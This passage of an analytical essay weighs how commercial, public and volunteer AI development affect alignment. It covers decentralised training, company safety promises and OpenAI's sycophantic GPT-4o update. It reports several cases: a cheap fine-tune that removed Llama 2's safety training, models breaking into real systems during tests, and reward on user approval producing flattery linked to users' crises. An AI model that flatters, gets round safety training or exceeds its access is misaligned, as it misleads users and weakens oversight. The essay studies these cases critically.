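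Public projects have far less computing power than the largest companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the larger Apertus model at 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 1/74 as many. At the speed they expect from a repeat run, all 10,752 chips of Alps would need seven years, doing nothing else, to match Grok 4's total. There is also a large gap in funding. Anthropic's computing and other commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, 27 times the six-year budget that the American task force proposed for NAIRR.

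Rich governments could close much of that gap, since they spend far more than this on defence. Few have shown any sign of wanting to. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook. That is plausible for new alignment techniques, but not for finding out what a particular frontier model will do.

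To test companies' AI models, a public body needs access to them more than it needs its own model. The AI Security Institute has tested models before release without having trained anything comparable. However, it has depended on the companies' consent, and the public-sector case is weaker wherever a company can decide what public testers can see. A legal right of access for testers would cost far less than a public frontier laboratory.

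## The case for volunteer and decentralised development

Companies, charities and government laboratories each put a small group in charge of what a model learns. Supporters of volunteer and decentralised development want to open that work to anyone who will help. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research argues for its own shared training network on the grounds that concentrated development nearly guarantees models that follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'". In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lina Srivastava asks funders to back cooperatives and community groups so that the people AI harms can help govern it.

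Whether volunteer and decentralised development could work depends on the task. A volunteer can rate a chatbot's answer in a minute on a phone, but training a frontier model takes months and many thousands of chips.

### When volunteers can do without an employer

In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Benkler (2002) tried to explain why thousands of programmers had built the Linux operating system when most had no boss telling them to and no buyer paying them. He saw this as a third way of organising work, alongside firms and markets, and called it peer production.

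The advantage of peer production is in matching people to tasks. A manager has to guess which employee suits a job and can choose only from the firm's staff. In peer production, anyone can look through the work and pick what suits them, and people usually know their own skills and interests better than a manager does. Some will overrate themselves, so the project needs a way to find and remove their mistakes.

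Benkler expects peer production to thrive when work can be divided into independent, mostly small pieces and combining them takes little effort. Combining them includes rejecting careless or malicious work. In one of his examples, tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars, five minutes at a time. Each crater was a separate job, and errors averaged out when enough people marked the same one. Peer production mostly doesn't suit novels, because chapters written by strangers rarely form a single story.

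People also need less motivation to do small tasks. Someone who would never work unpaid for a year may give five minutes out of curiosity. Benkler doesn't claim that volunteers always beat firms, and his argument relies on cheap equipment. By 2002 a home computer was enough to write software or an encyclopedia article, so the scarce resource was human creativity.

### Which alignment work divides into small pieces

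Much of the human work in post-training meets Benkler's conditions. A volunteer can write one good answer, or choose the better of two, without knowing what anyone else has done. Several people can rate the same answer, and software can combine their ratings into a reward signal. Finding faults also suits a crowd, which will try more strange requests than a small safety team. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models in search of failures.

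Volunteers can also debate the rules a model should follow, as Wikipedia's editors debate theirs. Proposing a rule is easy, but combining the proposals takes a lot of work. A model can't both give and refuse the same medical advice, so somebody has to settle the disagreement.

Training runs are poorly suited to volunteer development. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so people can't do the steps separately and combine them afterwards. The equipment is also expensive, and one bad setting can ruin months of work. Some safety tests are unsuitable because a project open to anonymous strangers can't keep their contents secret. For example, the questions and correct answers used to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus are themselves hazardous.

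### Four volunteer projects

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Its volunteers assembled the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and trained a series of models on borrowed chips. Google supplied the computing for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave did so for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in 2022. In 2023 the group, which is still active, became a non-profit institute with paid staff and published Pythia, a set of 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained these models on text in the same order and released 154 saved versions of each, so researchers can watch a fault develop during training.

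The company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a year-long collaboration that began in May 2021 and built the language model BLOOM. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released. The French state provided about 1.08 million chip-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience wound down as planned after releasing the model in July 2022, and some of its organisers went on to a project on models that write code, but anyone can still download BLOOM.

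OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION, worked directly on alignment. On its website, volunteers wrote requests, answered them as the assistant would, and ranked one another's answers. The data released in April 2023 contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers. The organisers then used donated computing to fine-tune existing models, including Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. They ended the project later that year and left the data for others to use.

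Those volunteers had no revenue target, but they weren't representative of the public. In the project's survey, 89 per cent of contributors identified as male, and the median age was 26. Volunteers can also favour flattering answers, so Lange's point about sycophancy applies to OpenAssistant as much as to OpenAI.

For its Aya project, Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, recruited 2,997 contributors from 119 countries to write and correct examples in their own languages. They produced 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages, many of which commercial developers had served poorly. Cohere's researchers combined these with translated and existing data to train a 13-billion-parameter model on Google's chips, and released it in February 2024 for any use, including commercial use. Later Aya models, such as Aya Expanse, have licences that forbid others from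 using them commercially.

The volunteers in these projects supplied text, ratings, code and expertise, as Benkler's theory would predict, but the expensive chips came from companies or a government. A sponsor that can withdraw the chips has some power over what the volunteers build, even if it never uses that power.

### A model built with consent

A developer that isn't seeking profit can still take other people's work. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied without permission.

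*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) proposes developing generative AI the way Wikipedia is developed, using only material that people willingly provide. Contributors would add labelled text to open databases, and anyone could build tools or models from them. Donations would pay for computing and give contributors some income. Old versions of the models would stay available, whereas a company can withdraw a model that people rely on.

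Feldman and colleagues admit that collecting enough good data this way may be impossible. They also doubt that volunteers could curate it without automated tools, which could add their own biases, and ask who would act as gatekeeper. The amount of text used to train large models supports their doubts. English Wikipedia has about 5 billion words after 25 years, while the Swiss model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as much text.

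They cite as an encouraging sign a collection of 500 billion copyright-free words, which the French start-up Pleias published in 2024. That is only a small fraction of Apertus's total. Being free of copyright also doesn't mean the text was given with consent, because many of its authors are dead and nobody asked them. Getting consent is much more practical in post-training, where OpenAssistant and Aya got useful results from a few hundred thousand contributions. A project could pretrain on legally open text and rely on consenting volunteers for the examples and ratings that shape the model's conduct. That would meet only part of Feldman and colleagues' aim, but it is the part most relevant to alignment.

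### Training one model in many places

Feldman and colleagues also mention sahajBERT, a Bengali language model that 40 volunteers trained by pooling their computers. If pooling worked for large models, volunteers could train them without a sponsor's data centre.

The obstacle is communication between machines. When many machines train one model, each holds a copy of the weights, processes different text and calculates changes to the weights. The machines then combine their changes so that every copy is identical before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the computation for each step takes ten seconds and the machines exchange changes after every step, they spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

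Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the machines work alone for much longer. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Every worker, which may be a whole cluster of chips, receives the same weights.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the text for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
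4. The system averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared weights, and starts again.

In the simplest version, a weight that starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 on one worker and 0.96 on another becomes 0.93. DiLoCo also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds, which gave better results in the tests. With the 10-billion-parameter model, the workers would now train for 5,000 seconds between 160-second exchanges, so they would spend about 3 per cent of the time waiting.

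DiLoCo averages copies of a model that have drifted apart, which could have produced a worse model. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it with eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, while conventional training with the same computing and running time scored 15.30. Doing all the work sequentially scored 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore did no worse than the realistic alternative, conventional training in the same time, though the largest model they tried had only 400 million parameters.

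Home connections are slower than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits a second as a typical consumer upload speed. At that speed, sending 20 gigabytes takes 44 minutes. CrowdGPT, a shared training project, starts from a file of about one gigabyte, which holds roughly half a billion parameters. Sending that file would take just over two minutes. Larger projects compress the changes, usually by rounding the numbers and sending only the biggest ones.

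Reinforcement learning is easier to decentralise than pretraining. Many machines can generate answers using a slightly outdated copy of the model while a smaller group updates the weights. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Much of a model's behaviour comes from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, so decentralising this stage may matter more for alignment than decentralising pretraining. However, Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

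### The largest runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest decentralised pretraining run as of March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 17 per round. Each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging model changes that had been compressed more than 146-fold.

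Anyone could join without approval, so the project had to guard against cheats. A program called a validator tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also compared improvement on the text a participant was supposed to use with improvement on other text, and penalised anyone who seemed to have copied someone else's work. This is the low-effort quality control that Benkler's theory requires. However, these tests measure prediction, so they might miss a change that improved prediction and also planted a hidden fault.

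Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 per cent against 84.3. These results show that decentralised training works, but because Llama 2 dates from 2023, they don't show that Covenant-72B can compete with current models.

The table compares the computing used by several open projects with the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The figures for BLOOM, Consilience and Covenant-72B use the standard approximation of six calculations per parameter per token.

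| Model | Year | Where it trained | Calculations | Fraction of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | Public supercomputer | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,300 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Internet, approved participants | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,300 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | Internet, approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Internet, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,100 |
| Marin 535B (planned total) | 2026 | Donated data-centre chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/190 |

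Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised training run, used only about a quarter more computing than BLOOM had four years earlier. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, planned to use nearly six times as much as Covenant-72B, on chips from a single donor. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the donor was the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and pretraining was due to finish on 1 December 2026. So far, a single large donor has been more useful for building a large open model than a decentralised network of contributors.

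Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the internet could support a frontier-scale training run but doubts that decentralised networks will gather enough chips for one this decade.

Epoch AI estimates how far decentralised training networks could grow by comparing them with two existing networks. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached the greatest computing power of any volunteer computing project. At its peak rate, 100 days of training would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, similar to the original GPT-4 but about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4. The Bitcoin network, whose participants expect to make money, has equipment worth about $30 billion, enough for a training run several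 times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training networks could become 30 times larger if they rely on goodwill, and up to 3,000 times larger if they pay participants.

Splitting training among more workers also lowers the model's quality. Going from one worker to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 workers would need six times as much computing as one data centre to produce an equally good model.

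### Tokens bring the market back

Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in a digital token called TAO for supplying computing power. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than most hobbyists could afford.

The participants' pay depended on TAO's market price. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, announced it was leaving Bittensor after a dispute over who controlled the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. This cut the value of token earnings across the network by about 15 per cent, including for people who had no part in the dispute.

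The payments also favour one kind of work. Covenant-72B's validator rewarded changes that made the model better at predicting text, which is the measured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. Participants earned nothing for making the model safer. The network could instead reward good scores on safety tests, but that would give participants a reason to train for the tests. Benkler also argues that in some settings money displaces the social rewards that bring volunteers to a project.

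Some decentralised projects don't pay in tokens, but few are free of commercial pressure. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis, which organised most of the other large runs, are companies with investors. The strongest examples of non-commercial work are still the volunteer projects that used borrowed chips in one place.

### What openness offers, and what it risks

Most of these projects publish their weights, so outsiders can study and alter the models, as they can with Ai2's Olmo. Some publish much more, such as Marin, whose team posts its code, data recipes, training measurements and failed experiments as it works, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Before the main run, the team trained four smaller models, noticed a warning sign of instability and changed the training method to prevent it. Other developers can use that lesson without repeating the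 experiments.

Marin's team also publicly forecast how well the finished model would predict text. If alignment researchers made similar forecasts about dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, outsiders could check whether the researchers understood their models well enough to foresee problems.

The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can change the model for every user that day, but it can't change copies on other people's computers. Safety training offers little protection. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one chip and less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2's chat models. The largest version then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in two tests. A licence can forbid harmful uses, as BLOOM's does, but a criminal can ignore it.

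Defenders of open release reply that critics should count only the danger it adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that many studies of misuse did not compare open models with what people could already do using search engines and other tools. This is a good defence of BLOOM, which is far less capable than models people can easily get elsewhere. The defence becomes less convincing as an open model approaches the frontier, because the model may then let criminals do things they couldn't do before. Models near the frontier are also the ones alignment researchers most need to study.

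Removing dangerous knowledge from training data may ease this conflict. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even with further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. Filtering also works only for hazards that developers can identify in advance, and it doesn't stop a model from pursuing the wrong aims.

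Decentralised training makes it harder to withhold a model. Every participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy of the weights during training, so if a late test had revealed a serious danger, the organisers could not have kept the model private. Pluralis instead splits the weights among participants, so no machine needs to hold the whole model and people can join with smaller computers. But somebody still has to decide who may use the finished model and when to shut it down.

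Governments would have less control too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are convenient to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organisations. Training over the internet with no central point of control would escape such regulation. Epoch AI therefore expects that governments will be able to use data centres to regulate only models too large for decentralised networks to train, and that this size threshold will rise as the networks grow.

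## Evidence on what companies study, publish and promise

If revenue pulls alignment work away from the public interest, some sign of it should appear in what companies research and in whether they keep their safety promises when doing so becomes expensive. Both leave a public record, although the companies write much of it themselves.

### Which subjects companies research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

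The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a public research database, for terms such as "language model", and added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then kept only papers that contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half. They used an OpenAI model to screen the titles and abstracts of the rest, which removed about two-thirds, and to sort each remaining paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing, or ethics and bias. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there.

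By this count, 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities' were about safety and reliability. This seems to contradict the claim that revenue crowds out safety research, but companies may be more willing to publish safety research than work that would help a competitor, which would raise their percentage even if they did no more safety research. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

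Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for eight areas where AI already in use could do harm. Only 4 per cent of company papers covered any of them. The team blames commercial incentives for much of this neglect, because evidence of harm can reduce sales and help people who sue the companies.

However, the universities had no chatbots to sell, and only 6 per cent of their papers were of this kind. At that rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers out of roughly 1,500, instead of 67. Most of the neglect therefore needs an explanation that also applies to universities.

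The areas differ a good deal, as the counts show when converted to papers per 1,000.

| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracy | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and other behavioural risks | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure standards | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
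| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies studied inaccuracy twice as often as universities did, which fits the argument that markets push companies to fix faults that customers notice. In the other seven areas together, companies published about 30 papers per 1,000 and universities more than 50. The profit motive could explain some of that gap, but the search was crude. For example, it counted papers that mentioned hospitals or clinicians, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were safety research. Some of the universities' lead may come from researchers building medical tools rather than looking for harm.

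Behavioural risks are a better test, because a company that profits from engagement has a strong reason to ignore them. The two rates were almost equal for these risks, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Critics of the companies can reasonably reply that universities may neglect these harms because companies hold the conversation records that would reveal them. Commercial secrecy could therefore be lowering both figures. Academics may also follow the companies' lead, since other researchers cite a company paper 78 times on average and a university paper 22 times. The study doesn't test either explanation.

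Strauss and colleagues name a second cause besides money: a philosophy that treats future AI as a threat to human existence and so directs attention to the model instead of its uses. By contrast, Trout expects competition to make companies fix everyday faults and neglect catastrophes. Counting topics can't show which view is right about what the public needs, so a count alone can't measure distortion.

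The categories also exaggerate the contrast. Strauss and colleagues classify all alignment research as pre-deployment work, even if it corrects a fault that users found. They leave out system cards, in which companies report their tests of new models. They found almost no company research on the safety of AI agents, which have since become a large part of the business, so the count describes an earlier stage of the industry.

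### What companies keep to themselves

Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had started delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind had also taken charge of Google's Gemini models and was no longer purely a research laboratory. But Strauss and colleagues also found notable declines at Microsoft and three of the universities, which secrecy at DeepMind can't explain.

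Outsiders probably lose more from the secrecy around how people use AI. A company can see what users ask, how long they stay and where its model fails. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics limited samples of these records and accredited auditors more of them under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators compel disclosure. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because claimants' lawyers could use the same records that help researchers find harmful patterns.

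### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 per cent.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never kept the promise. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups.

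If those accounts are right, work that brought in revenue crowded out safety research, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Office politics may also have contributed, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

Companies can keep a vague promise more easily than a specific one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, a claim that nobody outside the company can check.

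### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document in which a frontier company set out what it would do if its models became dangerous. The policy defined levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

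Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Its main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism).

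When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic added that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

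Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

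Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such a case and Anthropic has not matched their safeguards. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to release would be strongest. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

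Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, then decided that being honest about the limits was better than making a promise Anthropic would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which it had found it could sustain. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must get outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April.

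Anthropic's reasoning may be sincere and right. A charity developing frontier AI could reach the same conclusion if it had the same opinion of its rivals, so the revision is better evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises than that the profit motive does. But Anthropic had a financial interest in its conclusion, and it acknowledges in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

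### Researchers who left

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. As Stanciuc explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

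Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He gave up money to speak, which makes him a credible witness to the mood among researchers, but his account doesn't include a case in which Anthropic put revenue before safety.

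Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and within days he published his essay calling for slower progress.

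David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose expertise they need, but they would also lose the staff most likely to object to a dangerous release. Those who left would lose access to the most capable models. Bengio has an interest in the advice being followed, since his own laboratory, LawZero, needs the same kind of researcher.

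### Damaging findings and outside evaluators

Companies do publish facts that could hurt their business. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. In October 2024, it had listed lapses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, including finishing one set of tests three days late and running others without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. But a company chooses what to disclose, so outsiders need another way to find out what it has left out.

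Embedded evaluators could provide one. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

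Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them, but the role he outlines is to check and report, not to stop a release. The companies also volunteered and may later withdraw. Some evaluators have commercial interests too. Apollo and Goodfire, for example, are both businesses that sell products in the AI industry. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and success.

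### Whether warnings of catastrophe are a strategy

Some critics suspect that even the most alarming statements from AI companies serve the companies' interests. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of this suspicion. One is that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. Another is that they talk about extinction to distract people from plagiarism and other present harms. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that restrict AI to a few large firms.

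Alexander thinks all of these are clearly false. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Bengio campaign about the danger and don't work for a major AI company, while LeCun runs one and isn't worried. Commercial interest can also encourage people to play down a risk.

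The leaders were also giving these warnings before their companies existed. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. At OpenAI in 2017 he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how it could raise more money and win. OpenAI was still a non-profit then, so its leaders were competitive without pressure from shareholders.

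Alexander gives strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger, but people can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits their business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down together, the leader is likely to stay in front. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

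Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to enrich them at their customers' expense. He also wants governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators. This could be a good law, but most of its new costs would fall on Anthropic's rivals, because Anthropic already has such evaluators.

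Some policies Anthropic supports don't fit the theory that it wants to shut out small competitors. In its scaling policy, it asks that any oversight system spare smaller developers unnecessary work. The California safety law it endorsed in 2025 puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. In 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. All of these donors have a financial interest in how AI is regulated, whatever they believe about its dangers.

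## Evidence on how models behave

Commercial pressure matters most to the public if it changes how models treat people. Researchers can investigate this by reconstructing how a company came to release a badly behaved model, or by giving models commercial goals in experiments and recording what changes. The best-documented such release is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

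### The update that flattered users

Most public information about the training comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week after the release. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

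An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 5 and 9. Once users' ratings make up more than a fifth of the total, the flattering answer scores higher overall, and at 30 per cent it leads by 7.6 to 7.1. Training then makes flattery more common, even though nobody asked for it and the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

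The new version did well in most of OpenAI's tests and also in A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions of a product. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had liked it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and the company found that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

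For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees told them that the new version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI says its A/B tests track "usage patterns", among other things, but it does not report such a result in its account of this update.

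The two accounts also differ over the warnings. OpenAI said its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled a more specific warning than the one it later described.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on users' approval contributed to the flattery, and that OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to its testers' unease. According to the employees, one of those numbers measured growth. Neither source shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering model in order to increase use. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that the episode was a simple training and testing error. Users' ratings were probably easier to maximise than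 the main signal, and AI researchers tend to trust measurements over hunches. Lambert adds that the people who train models' behaviour at leading laboratories are not thinking about retention at all.

Lambert may be right about the trainers, but return rates can still affect how the released model behaves if managers use them to choose between finished versions. Engineers made many candidates for the April update. If flattery brings users back, a company that picks the candidate with the best return rate will tend to pick one that flatters. A charity could make the same mistake, since it might also treat returning users as a sign that its model is useful, which is the reason OpenAI gives for tracking them. But a company that needs growth has an extra reason to trust the measure.

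### A safer model and a target for growth

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

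The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. The April update cannot explain all of them, because one teenager who died had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

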